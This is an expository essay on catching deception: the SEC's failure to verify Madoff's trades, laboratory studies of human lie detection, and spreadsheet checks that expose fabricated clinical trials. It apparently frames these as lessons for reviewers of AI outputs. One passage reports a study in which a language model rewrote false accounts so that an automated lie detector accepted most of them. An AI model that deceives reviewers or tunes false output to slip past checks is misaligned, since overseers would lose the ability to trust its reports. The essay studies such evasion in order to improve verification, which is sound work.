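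From 1992 on, the SEC examined Madoff's investment business three times and investigated it twice without uncovering his fraud. The agency's inspector general explained why to the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009). His office, which investigates the SEC itself, had searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. He found that SEC staff had received six substantial complaints and had caught Madoff in contradictions, but had never verified his trading with an independent third party.

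### An ordinary return and an extraordinary steadiness

Madoff's customers received statements listing fictitious trades in the shares of large companies. His firm also acted as custodian, meaning it supposedly held the shares, so customers had no statement from an outside bank to compare with his. Much of the money came through "feeder funds", which collected it from investors and passed it on to him.

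He called his strategy a "split-strike conversion". He said that he bought 40 to 50 stocks from the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, and protected them with options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, which limits losses. A call option gives its owner the right to buy at a fixed price, so whoever sells one gives up gains above that price. Madoff claimed to buy puts and to pay for them largely by selling calls. If the puts take effect 5% below the starting price and the calls 5% above it, then, leaving aside dividends and the cost of the options, the return over the month is

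$$r = \min\{\max\{r_{\text{index}},\,-5\%\},\,+5\%\}$$

The strategy limits large monthly gains and losses but leaves smaller ones unchanged. A 12% fall in the index becomes a 5% loss and an 8% rise becomes a 5% gain, but a 3% fall is still a 3% loss.

Bernard and Boyle (2009), in *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, compared this strategy with the results of Fairfield Sentry, one of the largest feeder funds. They simulated the strategy month by month on the broader S&P 500, with options set 5% above and below the starting price. Volatility here means the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how widely they spread around their average.

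| December 1990 to October 2008 | Average yearly return | Yearly volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Fairfield Sentry, as reported | 10.59% | 2.45% |
| S&P 500 | 9.64% | 14.28% |
| Simulated strategy | 11.68% | 10.72% |

The reported return was close to that of the index, so anyone who compared the two averages would have found little to question. A reported return of 40% a year would have prompted questions. Steady returns are also easy to mistake for safe ones, because low volatility usually means low risk. Bernard and Boyle calculated that the reported returns were worth about 6% a year above the risk-free rate even to very cautious investors.

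Each month looked ordinary as well. If monthly returns follow a bell curve, about 92% of months like Fairfield's fall between −0.4% and 2.1%, and so do about 31% of months from the simulated strategy. A reviewer who flagged every month in that range would flag nearly a third of an honest manager's results. If the months are also independent, a series like Fairfield's stays in the range for twelve months running about 38% of the time, while the simulated strategy does so about once in a million attempts. The likelihood ratio therefore rises from about 3 for one month to about 400,000 for a year. Statisticians look for similar excess regularity in data from suspect clinical trials.

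Harry Markopolos, an investment manager who warned the SEC about Madoff several times, had access to nearly 15 years of these results. According to *The Rat Without Tail*, he was amazed that Fairfield had reported only seven losses, all tiny, in 14½ years. On the same bell-curve assumption, the simulated strategy would have had about 65 losing months.

Choosing different options would not have closed the gap. Moving the two limits closer together makes the returns smoother but also pulls them towards the risk-free rate, which is all that is left when the limits meet. The firm Riskdata varied the prices, durations and timing of the options and could not reproduce the reported returns with any combination, according to *Quantitative tests pointed to Madoff fraud, says Riskdata*.

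Even the average return was harder to achieve than the table suggests. When Bernard and Boyle used more realistic option prices, which made puts cost more and calls bring in less, the simulated return fell by about five percentage points a year. They cite another analysis that matched Madoff's results only by assuming that stock-picking added 8.5% a year. They point out that someone who could pick stocks that well would not have needed to buy so much protection.

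Smooth returns are evidence of fraud only if their claimed source would normally produce less steady ones. A savings account has smoother returns than Madoff's fund reported, and involves no fraud. A better forger could also have passed the test by inventing some bad months, but he would have lost the steadiness that attracted investors, and they might have tried to withdraw money that he did not have.

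### Too few options in the market

Markopolos also argued that the volume of options Madoff said he traded was unrealistic, an argument that did not depend on judging what good returns look like. Madoff supposedly managed billions of dollars, and his strategy needed puts covering roughly the full value of the shares. The 2005 version of Markopolos's complaint, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed the options volume among about 30 warning signs.

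Employees of an investment firm that had money with Madoff worked through the same problem in emails that the SEC found in 2004. He could not be buying the options on an exchange, because the exchange's trading volume was too small. If he was buying them privately, somebody had to be selling them and taking on the risk of a market fall, and the employees found it inconceivable that enough sellers existed. Other firms that looked into Madoff found no sign of anyone who had traded options with him.

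This reasoning comes close to an independent check, because Madoff could not alter the exchange's published volumes. In 2005, however, he changed his story and told SEC examiners that he had stopped using options after January 2004.

### What the staff asked and what they accepted

In 1992 the SEC learned of an unregistered investment company that offered "100%" safe investments with high and very steady returns. The staff suspected a Ponzi scheme and found that Madoff held all the money. They concentrated on his associate, who ran the company, and made sure its customers were repaid. They seem not to have considered that Madoff might have used other clients' money for the repayment. It proved only that he could find that amount of cash, as with the small withdrawals that romance-baiting scammers allow.

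The staff also wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps a central record of the securities that US brokers hold, but they got the records from Madoff instead. HealthSouth's auditors made a similar mistake with the altered invoice.

In May 2003 a hedge fund manager complained that nobody could reproduce Madoff's returns and that they bore no relation to the stock market. The SEC's examination office in Washington took more than six months to begin work. It then looked for *front-running*, in which a broker who knows about a customer's large order trades ahead of it. Front-running could have explained steady profits, but the complaint had not mentioned it. Managers said the group chose front-running because it was their area of expertise, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities*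 (2009), written by outside experts.

The examiners drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers, which then regulated brokers, for Madoff's trading data. They never sent it, and later said the data would have taken too long to review. Their supervisors moved them to another project, and they did not return to this one.

The emails from 2004 led the New York office to examine Madoff in 2005, again mainly for front-running. Neither office knew about the other's work until Madoff told the New York team. He told them that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, then "closer to 15". He also claimed to have stopped using options, which contradicted the emails and two press articles from 2001. Fairfield's trade confirmations for January 2005, which his own firm gave the examiners, also showed options trades.

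The New York team did ask one source outside Madoff's control. Madoff had said that Barclays cleared trades for his brokers in London, and the examiners wrote to the bank. Barclays replied that his firm had recently opened an account there, with no recent transactions, and that a Madoff company also dealt with a British affiliate of the bank. The assistant director assumed that the trades had gone through the foreign broker, according to passages of the inspector general's report reprinted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*. That explanation was plausible, but nobody contacted the affiliate.

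In June 2005 an examiner concluded that Madoff was not front-running, noted that his timing was "excellent", and guessed that he had good information about European orders. The examiners wanted to visit the feeder funds, but their supervisor refused, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money. The examiners closed the examination without knowing where the returns came from. Ruling out front-running should have made them more suspicious, because it removed one of the few explanations for the returns that involved real trading.

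The last investigation followed Markopolos's 2005 complaint, which called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". The enforcement staff doubted the complaint almost immediately and spent most of their time on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. Madoff testified in May 2006 and attributed his returns to a perfect "gut feel" for the market, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Madoff's lies weren't scrutinized*. Kotz found that the staff accepted his evasive or contradictory answers "as plausible".

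The examiners also had ways to test Madoff's answers. They asked the NASD whether he held options on a particular date, learned that he held none, and took no further steps. They drafted a letter to the European firms he said he traded with, but did not send it. Madoff also gave them his DTC account number. He later told the inspector general's office that he thought "it was the end game, over" because he expected them to call DTC the following Monday.

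Madoff registered as an adviser in 2006, and the fraud went on for another two and a half years. In March 2008 an informant told the SEC that Madoff kept two sets of records. Madoff reassured hesitant investors by telling them that the SEC had examined him. The examiners had learned almost nothing about whether his trades were real, but investors took the examinations as evidence that he was honest.

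### What confirmation would have shown

*Independent confirmation* means asking a party the suspect does not control, through a channel the suspect did not supply. The experts behind the SEC Office of Inspector General's review tried this on the records from 2005. Madoff's paperwork showed Fairfield holding a total of 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies on 26 January 2005. DTC's records showed that his whole firm had held 90,200, about one four-hundredth as many.

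They also compared four days of trading for another client, the Kingate funds, with the trades that Madoff's firm had reported to NASDAQ. The firm's reported total should have been larger than Kingate's trades alone, because the firm also traded for other brokers. Instead, for every stock on every day, Kingate's statements showed two to twelve times as many shares traded as the firm had reported.

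The feeder funds and their auditors could not get this data without special legal authority. Investors could suspect Madoff, but only the SEC and a few other organisations could carry out this check.

Even these comparisons had gaps. Madoff claimed to trade in Europe before the US markets opened, and the American records would not have included those trades. The experts thought the market was too thin for such large volumes to be likely, but proving that the trades had not happened would have required help from abroad. On some days, Fairfield's entire portfolio was supposedly in US Treasury bills, which many institutions in several countries could hold. An examiner who compared shareholdings on one of those days would have found no discrepancy. A suspect who knows which records a reviewer can check has a reason to make false claims that those records don't cover.

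Confirmation can also fail because the reply is false. Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, collapsed in December 2003 after Bank of America declared that a letter showing €3.95 billion in the account of a Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands was forged. The auditors had requested confirmation of the account and received the letter on the bank's letterhead. According to press accounts, they had let the request go out through Parmalat's own mail, which gave the company the chance to intercept it and write the reply.

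The PCAOB's current standard on confirmation, AS 2310, is meant to address this weakness. It applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Auditors must confirm cash held by third parties, or obtain evidence by directly accessing information that a knowledgeable outside source maintains. They must choose what to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies themselves, and consider signs that somebody has intercepted or altered a reply. These rules make it harder to tamper with requests and replies, but they offer much less protection if the person at the bank is part of the fraud.

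After Madoff's fraud, the experts recommended that SEC examiners check a sample of trades or balances with outside parties whenever there are specific allegations of fraud, and the examination office agreed. Such a check is independent, but it is triggered by suspicion, so a fraud that nobody complains about could still escape. Tax authorities avoid this problem for much ordinary income because employers and banks report it to them whether or not anyone is suspicious.

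### Was Madoff implausible all along?

One could object that this fraud never looked ordinary. Several private firms with no power to demand documents examined Madoff's claims and decided not to trust him. Kotz writes that the SEC's examiners accepted even answers that seemed implausible. On this view, the SEC's staff failed because they were inexperienced and careless, and better reviewers would have caught Madoff just by judging whether his claims were plausible.

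Options specialists found Madoff's claims absurd, so the case is poor evidence that a lie can be made to look normal to everyone. Whether an output looks plausible depends on who reads it. Madoff's figures looked plausible to investors who compared returns with the market, and to the SEC's examiners, who were the wrong people to send because they knew more about front-running than about investment performance.

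More checking of the kind the examiners were already doing would probably not have helped. The New York team spent several months reviewing documents and interviewing Madoff, and most of what they learned came from him. When they noticed a contradiction, they usually asked him about it, which gave him another chance to explain.

The warning signs are also easier to see in hindsight. The SEC receives hundreds of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals a year, and many must contain confident accusations that are wrong. The enforcement staff thought the complaints about Madoff were nonsense, but comparing his statements with the Depository Trust Company's records would have helped even a reviewer who believed that.

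The specialists' doubts protected their own clients but did not stop the fraud. Bernard and Boyle wrote in 2009 that the fraud would probably still be running if not for the 2008 financial crisis.

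## Laboratory tests of how well people judge a lie by its plausibility

Nobody could score the SEC's examiners while they were questioning Madoff, because the truth came out only later. In laboratory tests, psychologists know which statements are lies because they ask volunteers to lie or tell the truth. They then show the statements to other volunteers and count how many judgements are right.

### The standard experiment

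Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, ran a typical test. They filmed 14 people, who each described one bad experience they had really had, such as an accident or a crime, and one they had made up. The research assistants knew the speakers and could therefore verify which stories were true. Each of 246 judges then watched, heard or read eight accounts, four true and four false, and decided whether each was truthful. The accounts averaged about a minute and a half.

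The judges recognised 59% of the true accounts and 38% of the false ones. They therefore called true accounts deceptive slightly more often (41%) than false ones, a likelihood ratio just below 1. Judges who read transcripts did about as well as those who watched the videos.

*Accuracy of deception judgments*, Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis, pooled 206 documents with 24,483 judges, who had no special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, so they called 57% of statements true although only half were. Psychologists call this tendency to believe more statements than the evidence warrants *truth bias*. The results varied little between studies. Judges did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see, and speakers motivated to be believed looked more deceptive.

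### How much plausibility reveals

In 2003 the psychologist Bella DePaulo and her colleagues pooled research on 158 possible signs of lying, including how plausible the story sounded, which had been measured in only nine samples. *Plausibility* (Vrij, Deeb and colleagues, 2021) reports that true stories sounded more plausible than false ones in the pooled research. The effect was small (d = 0.23, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), but plausibility ranked eighth among the 50 signs that researchers had examined more than five times.

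To see what a judge could do with such a sign, suppose that plausibility ratings follow a bell curve for lies and another for truths, with equal spreads, and that half the statements are lies. The best policy is then to flag everything below the midpoint between the two averages. Each average is d/2 standard deviations from the midpoint, so the share of correct judgements is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(d/2) = \Phi(0.115) \approx 0.546$$

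where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its mean. A judge who made perfect use of plausibility, and of nothing else, would be right about 55% of the time.

That judge would flag 54.6% of lies and 45.4% of truths. This gap of nine percentage points is the total variation distance between the two sets of ratings, so no other way of using the ratings could produce a larger gap. The judges in the pooled studies had a gap of eight points. They may have been careless, but their poor performance can be explained without that.

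Plausibility may be a better guide to lying in some kinds of story. Vrij and colleagues reanalysed five of their own experiments, in which 885 people described real or invented trips, losses and memorable events. The researchers' own coders rated the plausibility of these accounts from 1 to 7. The effect sizes ranged from 0.71 to 1.18, which on the same assumptions would allow 64% to 72% accuracy. The coders' training may have contributed to these results.

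To find out what made a story sound plausible, the researchers compared the ratings with counts of details, *complications* (such as a hotel room that was too hot because the air conditioning had failed) and, in two experiments, checkable sources such as named witnesses or receipts. Complications and checkable sources predicted the ratings best. On average, the counts explained 37% of the variation in ratings, and the researchers think that some of the rest comes from knowing what is normal in a situation. For example, one man falsely claimed to be going from Tokyo to Barcelona for sightseeing. He offered details, complications and a hotel reservation, but his story still sounded wrong because the planned stay was less than 48 hours.

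People who really took a trip mention complications, such as broken air conditioning, more often than people who made the trip up. A complication is therefore evidence of honesty, as long as liars leave such details out. This is true even though, by the conjunction rule, a trip with broken air conditioning is less probable than a trip, because the judge has to decide whether the speaker is lying, not how probable the events are. Vrij and colleagues give several reasons why liars leave complications out: inventing them takes mental effort, liars prefer a simple story, and extra information can give investigators leads. The first two reasons apply less to a liar with time to prepare, and hardly at all to a language model, which can add a broken air conditioner with almost no effort.

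Although they found large effects, Vrij and colleagues advise against using plausibility to judge honesty for now, mainly because it is subjective and they can't explain to an investigator how to use it. The judges in the experiment by Bogaard and colleagues disagreed about how plausible liars sound: 38% thought that liars sound less plausible than honest people, 29% thought they sound more plausible, and 28% saw no difference.

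Better knowledge of the situation helps more. Vrij and colleagues describe a series of experiments in which some judges received background information, for example that a test was very difficult, before deciding whether someone with a high score had cheated. These judges were right 75% of the time, compared with 57% for judges without the information. They were still judging plausibility, but their expectations did not come from the liar. The options specialists who doubted Madoff had the same advantage.

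### Why people believe by default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine's *truth-default theory* holds that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious. In *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018), he explains that the theory treats liars and honest speakers as having the same motives, so watching for signs of a special mental state is the wrong approach. He recommends paying attention to what people say and the context, and persuading them to tell the truth. Levine at first blamed truth bias, the tendency to believe others, on flawed or lazy thinking, but he now considers it useful because it helps people reach correct conclusions.

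How often it does so depends on the base rate. If b is the share of statements that are lies, then

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-b) \times \text{share of truths believed} + b \times \text{detection rate}$$

In the pooled results, people judged 61% of truths and 47% of lies correctly. Their overall accuracy is therefore 54% when half the statements are lies and about 60% when 5% are. Someone who believed everything would catch no lies but would still score 50% in the first case and 95% in the second. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer catches rare lies. Levine warns that averaging over truths and lies hides the difference in accuracy between them, and that conclusions about accuracy at one base rate do not generalise to another.

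*The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Serota, Park and colleagues, 2014) tested the prediction in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. As predicted, accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages, with an average correlation of 0.61.

At the pooled rates, reviewers in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 50 lies would flag about 24 lies and 370 honest outputs. Only 6% of the flags would be right, and lies would still make up 4.4% of what passed, compared with 5% before the review. In practice, reviewers who expect few lies would probably flag far fewer outputs of both kinds. Street and Richardson, in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, told judges that 20%, 50% or 80% of speakers would be truthful, and found that these expectations influenced judgements early, while the speaker was still talking.

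If the theory is right, a deceiver can succeed without being convincing at every point, as long as nothing makes the listener start to doubt. A deception tuned to look ordinary avoids raising that doubt.

### Judging only the amount of detail

Individual experiments often look much more encouraging than the pooled results. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, combined 144 samples totaling 9,380 liars and truth tellers. Levine reports their finding that a statistical formula using all the cues in a study could classify about 68% of its statements correctly, with the strongest single cue accounting for most of that accuracy.

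The strongest cue changes from one study to the next, so a formula fitted to one set of recordings may fail on another. Levine and colleagues trained people to use four cues that earlier research had linked to lying. The trained group did worse than people with no training, because three of the four cues were linked to honesty in the recordings they saw. Levine also found that the more often researchers had studied a cue, the weaker its link to lying appeared.

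The amount of detail is the best candidate for a cue that lasts. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, suggested that judges should consider only detail. In two of their nine studies, 338 people recruited online read alibis by students who had either gone about their business on campus or pretended to steal an exam. One group judged whether each alibi was truthful. A second group, which did not know that the study was about lying, rated only how detailed each alibi was.

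The researchers averaged the ratings for each alibi and used the averages to classify it. Detail ratings classified 65% to 67% of the alibis correctly, compared with 50% to 52% for direct judgements of truthfulness. A third group rated how easily someone could check each alibi, and their ratings classified 69% to 70% correctly. These figures combine many raters' opinions, so a single reviewer would probably do worse. Detail ratings also did better in a similar comparison using German interview transcripts.

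The most striking result came from live interviews, in which four interviewers spoke to 44 people and accepted any account they scored at six or more out of ten for detail. They correctly classified 91% of the true accounts and 67% of the false ones. False accounts were therefore more than seven times as likely to be rejected as true ones (a likelihood ratio of more than 7), but this figure rests on only two honest people whom the interviewers wrongly disbelieved.

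Only the first four studies compared a single cue with unguided judgement. The last two compared detail alone with detail plus three other cues, and detail alone did better (59% against 54%, and 66% against 59%). Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated this comparison with 549 new participants. Judges with an explicit cut-off for detail did slightly better than judges who used several cues (67% against 64.2%), but judges without a cut-off did slightly worse (62.4%). Ignoring the other cues therefore seems to help little, if at all. Zickfeld and Elbæk did not retest whether judging detail is more accurate than intuition.

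Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, retested the detail rule in three studies and found that it raised accuracy by about 8, 15 and 25 percentage points. They also chose videos in which honest people looked away and liars kept eye contact, the opposite of what most people expect. With these videos, the gain almost disappeared in one study (59.5% accuracy with the rule, 56.8% without it) but was large in the next (68% with the rule, 39% without it).

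This is good evidence that people can follow the rule, but weaker evidence that the rule works on other lies. The videos all came from the same mock theft as the live interviews by Verschuere and colleagues, where honest accounts were known to be more detailed. Verschuere and colleagues caution that their liars were following instructions, and that people with more at stake may add detail to be believed. Madoff's fictitious trading statements were detailed, so a reviewer who went by detail would have approved them.

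Software that looks for such patterns is vulnerable to the same countermeasure. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026), an automated lie detector classified 90.6% of false accounts as true after a language model rewrote them, compared with 52.7% after people rewrote them.

### Asking for details that can be checked

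A story with few details sounds suspicious, but each detail a liar adds may expose the lie. Liars can avoid both problems by giving details that nobody can check, such as the taste of a cigarette smoked alone in a park. The *verifiability approach* is designed to exploit this strategy. Coders count the details that somebody could in principle check, because an identifiable person was present or because a camera, bank card or phone recorded the activity. Honest people are expected to give more of these details than liars.

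Interviewers can also tell people that they will check the details of their accounts. Most lie-detection methods get weaker when liars know about them, but this warning is supposed to make liars easier to tell apart from honest people. It encourages honest people to name witnesses and mention receipts, while liars have few they can safely offer.

In the original test of warning suspects that the interviewer would look for verifiable details, honest suspects gave about 18 such details on average and liars gave seven, an effect size of 1.14. *The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 72 participants. The liars stole and copied a statistics exam, while the honest participants spent 15 minutes on their usual business around campus. Both groups were given the warning and then wrote an alibi. Honest participants again gave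 more verifiable details, but the effect size was only 0.49. Counting all details, verifiable or not, distinguished the groups better, with an effect size of 0.80.

Two meta-analyses found similar effects. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) found an effect of 0.49. The effect was larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi and smaller when participants had an incentive to appear credible, which suggests the method may work less well on people who badly need to be believed. Palena, Caso and colleagues (2021), in *The Verifiability Approach*, found an effect of 0.42. Two of the four researchers on that paper had helped to invent the method. The replication team points out that at least one of the method's three inventors had co-written each of the 13 earlier reports that a review found. The team also cites a later study that found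 no effect.

The size of these effects matters less than the fact that coders in the experiments count checkable details without checking them. A liar who invents a witness scores as well as an honest person who names a real one. Madoff's account number at the Depository Trust Company would have counted in his favour. Counting such details is still a judgement of how the story looks, and it becomes an independent check only when somebody contacts the witness or asks for the footage.

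Even then, a liar can describe real events and leave out or alter only the part that matters. Someone who bought coffee before stealing an exam can produce a real receipt. An interviewer would have to ask for evidence of what the person was doing at the time of the theft.

### Holding back the evidence

Interviewers sometimes have evidence before they question a suspect, such as footage of the suspect entering an office. If the interviewer starts with the footage, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for the visit. In the *strategic use of evidence* technique, the interviewer asks for a full account, then asks where the suspect went that afternoon, and shows the footage only after the suspect has committed to an answer. A guilty suspect may deny the visit and contradict the footage, while an innocent one has little reason to hide it.

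*Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* warns that revealing too much evidence too early can help liars deceive convincingly. It recommends getting interviewees to address the evidence before they see it, or revealing it a little at a time.

The method relies on contradictions between a person's story and the evidence. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, which pools 52 studies with about 4,370 participants, found that liars contradicted the evidence much more often than honest people did (g = 1.38, where g is a version of d adjusted for small samples). Liars can't make their story fit facts they don't know the interviewer has, and the effect was larger when interviewers disclosed the evidence late or gradually. Contradictions between one telling of the story and the next revealed almost nothing, because liars can keep their own story straight. Reviewers therefore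 learn little by asking the same question twice and comparing the answers, although 76% of judges in the experiment by Bogaard and colleagues believed that liars are more inconsistent.

The formula used above for plausibility also lets us compare these signs. It assumes that scores follow bell curves and that lies and truths are equally common, so the accuracies it gives are approximate, especially for counts of details and contradictions.

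| What the reviewer goes by | Pooled effect size | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions between two tellings | 0.05 | 51% |
| Contradictions within one telling | 0.22 | 54% |
| Plausibility | 0.23 | 55% |
| Number of checkable details | 0.42 to 0.49 | 58% to 60% |
| Contradictions with evidence | 1.38 | 75% |

The best method in the table is also the most demanding, because the reviewer must already have evidence about what the suspect is lying about. This rules it out for lies that nobody suspects, unless the reviewer collects evidence routinely. The evidence also has to be right, since a wrong timestamp will make an honest person look like a liar. An honest person who misremembers will look like one too.

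The method also depends on secrecy. A suspect who knows or guesses what evidence the interviewer has can make their story fit it, and one who says very little gives the interviewer nothing to contradict. If an organisation always relies on the same hidden record, people will eventually learn to account for it.

An interviewer also has to act on what they find. The SEC's examiners had a contradiction of this kind in Madoff's account of his options trading, and they closed the examination anyway.

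### Students and practised liars

Most of these liars were volunteers who had a few minutes to prepare. In the replication of the verifiability approach, they had ten minutes, and a convincing alibi earned them entry into a draw for €35. The results may not apply to people who lie for a living.

Hartwig and Bond tested whether lies become easier to detect as experiments come closer to real investigations. According to Levine, they found that cues were about equally strong for students and other people, and that the liars' motivation made no difference. This is evidence against the idea that laboratory lies are hard to spot only because little is at stake. It is less informative about the effect of practice at lying, because a stranger with a strong motive may be telling a particular lie for the first time.

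Practised liars differ partly because of selection. Levine and his colleagues found that two speakers differed from each other much more than their lies differed from their truths. Effect sizes ranged from 0.41 to 2.72 for the cues that separated the speakers, and from 0.20 to 0.35 for those that separated lies from truths.

A similar spread in plausibility would help the best liars a great deal. If d = 0.23 and the plausibility of liars and honest people follows bell curves of equal width, a liar one standard deviation above the average liar sounds more plausible than 78% of honest people. About one liar in six does at least that well. A criminal gang can keep these liars and dismiss the rest, while an experiment averages over all of them. The romance-baiting workers also had scripts already tried on many targets, whereas a student's alibi is usually a first attempt.

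Vrij and colleagues note that real suspects know more about what people take for signs of lying and may be able to imitate honest people, though they don't always succeed. Suspects also tend to keep their stories short and simple, so a reviewer who looks for detail might catch some of them. But the same reviewer might also disbelieve an innocent suspect who is frightened and says little.

Laboratory tests also make lies harder to judge, because most judges see only a short recording and can't ask questions or look anything up. Levine describes a field trial at international airports in which security agents received two weeks of training in one of two methods. Agents who looked for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of the mock passengers sent by the researchers, while agents who questioned passengers about what they said caught two-thirds. But these mock passengers, like the liars in laboratory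 tests, had been told to lie. In *Proximity-Based Evidence Disclosure*, Oleszkiewicz, Madfors and colleagues argue that interview methods from the laboratory need adapting before investigators use them on real cases.

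## Fabricated clinical trials: summary tables against patient-level data

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance and compare the groups' outcomes. They send a medical journal a report with averages and percentages for each group, and editors usually judge the trial from that. Few journals ask for the spreadsheet of measurements, which has a row for each patient. Someone fabricating a trial has to invent only a few dozen believable numbers for the report, but thousands that fit together if the journal also requires the spreadsheet.

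In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020), then an editor at the journal, assessed 526 trials submitted to it between February 2017 and March 2020. He counted data as false if he found copied figures or rows, impossible values or wrong calculations. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought the false data would have led to its retraction after publication.

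| | Report only | Report and patient-level data |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 373 | 153 |
| Trials with false data | 6 (2%) | 67 (44%) |
| Zombie trials | 3 (1%) | 40 (26%) |

### What the spreadsheets revealed

A typical report described five measurements taken before treatment, while a typical spreadsheet had about 4,500 cells. Carlisle could rarely tell from either whether a single value was true, but a spreadsheet gave him far more data in which to look for suspicious patterns. He coloured cells by value so that repeats stood out, plotted each column in the order the authors had supplied, and looked separately at the digits after the decimal point.

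In one trial, the columns for one group contained repeated sequences of numbers, which he did not notice until the paper's fourth revision. The authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. Three other trials, all from the same authors, shared some patients, whose recorded age, height or weight differed between trials. He saw this only when he looked at the three spreadsheets together.

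One of the zombies was a trial he had edited himself. The journal provisionally accepted it in September 2018, he took it through five revisions, and it appeared in March 2019. That month the journal began routinely asking authors for their data, and it asked these authors for theirs. Their spreadsheet had 536 rows and 91 columns. When he sorted the rows by age, height and weight, he found several copied segments.

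Sorting helps a reader tell copied patients from real ones who match by chance. As a rough calculation, if patients can have any of 40 ages, 30 heights and 40 weights, all equally common and unrelated, two patients will match on all three about once in 48,000 pairs. The 536 patients form about 143,000 pairs, so around three pairs should match by chance. Sorting puts matching patients next to each other, so a reader can compare their other 88 columns. Two real patients will differ in many of those columns, while a copied patient will match the original.

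Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on that spreadsheet. Five rounds of revision had improved the report but had not exposed the copying, because it was in data he had not seen.

The three zombie trials he caught without patient-level data had cruder faults. One contained graphs and other data copied from a published paper. Another reported 23 p-values, 21 of which were wrong. The third gave 32 rates, such as 26 out of 100 patients, and every numerator was even. If odd and even numerators were equally likely and the rates were independent, that would happen in about one in four billion trials.

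### How fair the comparison is

The 2% and 44% figures come from different kinds of trial. Until early 2019, Carlisle asked for data mainly when a trial looked suspicious, and he did so for only 16 of 314 trials. The journal then began asking for data from every trial submitted from seven countries that sent it many papers: Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. He examined spreadsheets for 137 of the next 212 trials. Some of the gap is therefore probably due to which authors had to send data.

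A fairer comparison is between all the trials submitted before the change and all those submitted after it, with or without a spreadsheet. The share in which he found false data rose from 4% to 29%, and the share of zombies from 3% to 17%. A different mix of countries does not explain this, because the rise also appears within China, from 4 of 47 trials to 23 of 49. He may have become better at finding problems, or readier to see them, but such a large rise is hard to explain unless the spreadsheets helped a great deal.

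Suspicion was a poor guide to which data to request. Half of the 16 spreadsheets from the early period, when the journal requested data because it was suspicious of a trial, contained false data, but so did about 43% of the later ones, most of which it requested because of the country the trial came from. The early sample is small, so suspicion may have been somewhat more useful than these figures suggest.

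A bigger weakness is that Carlisle made all the judgements himself and knew who the authors were. He calls this the most important problem with his paper. He was less inclined to trust authors who had already submitted a zombie, and he asks whether this magnified a bias against trials from China and Egypt.

After the change, he found false data in 44% of spreadsheets from the seven countries and 41% of those from elsewhere, but he classified 31% of the first group as zombies and only one trial (3%) in the second. Most of the second group were probably trials the journal had provisionally accepted before requesting their data, so earlier review may have removed the worst ones. He may also have judged similar faults more harshly when they came from countries he distrusted. Assessors who did not know where the trials came from could have separated these explanations.

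Honest mistakes can also look like fraud. The journal published two trials with false data after the authors corrected what the editors took to be minor, unintentional errors. The 44% is therefore not a rate of fabrication, and even the 26% includes trials whose flaws Carlisle thought might be due to incompetence.

Ioannidis (2020), in *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*, points out that nobody measured whether a second assessor would have agreed, and that some of the odd patterns may be chance. But he thinks the true rate among these 153 trials is probably higher, because Carlisle caught "the obvious mess" and would have missed more skilful fabricators. The estimate in his title is much less reliable, because it applies the rates from this one journal to whole countries, including a 100% rate for Egypt based on seven trials.

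### Fabricated trials that otherwise looked normal

Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, looked for other features that might have identified the zombie trials. They studied 209 of the same trials and relied on the original verdicts, so they did not test whether those verdicts were right.

All 35 zombies in this group came with patient-level data. They had slightly fewer authors than the other trials, and their authors submitted them sooner after recruiting the last patient. All 35 were single-centre trials, as were 97% of the others. Authors had registered 94% of the zombies in advance, compared with 93% of the rest. The researchers concluded that none of these differences was large or consistent enough to identify a zombie.

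They also applied a standard checklist for bias in trials to the zombies and to 27 trials with less serious problems. They rated 34% of the zombies as high risk, compared with 44% of the others. Such a checklist is used to judge whether the described methods would give a fair result, and someone who invents a trial can describe excellent methods.

All the trials judged to be zombies had patient-level data, partly because that judgement depended on having the data. The 71 trials without patient-level data may have included zombies that nobody could recognise.

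### What authors did when editors asked

Most authors complied with requests for data, which might otherwise have been useless. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports on 68 trials that the same journal sent for peer review between June 2023 and February 2024. An editor asked all the authors for their data and statistical code. They sent data for 59 trials (87%) and code for 24 (35%). One group refused on ethical grounds, one would send data only if the journal accepted the paper, and one withdrew its paper.

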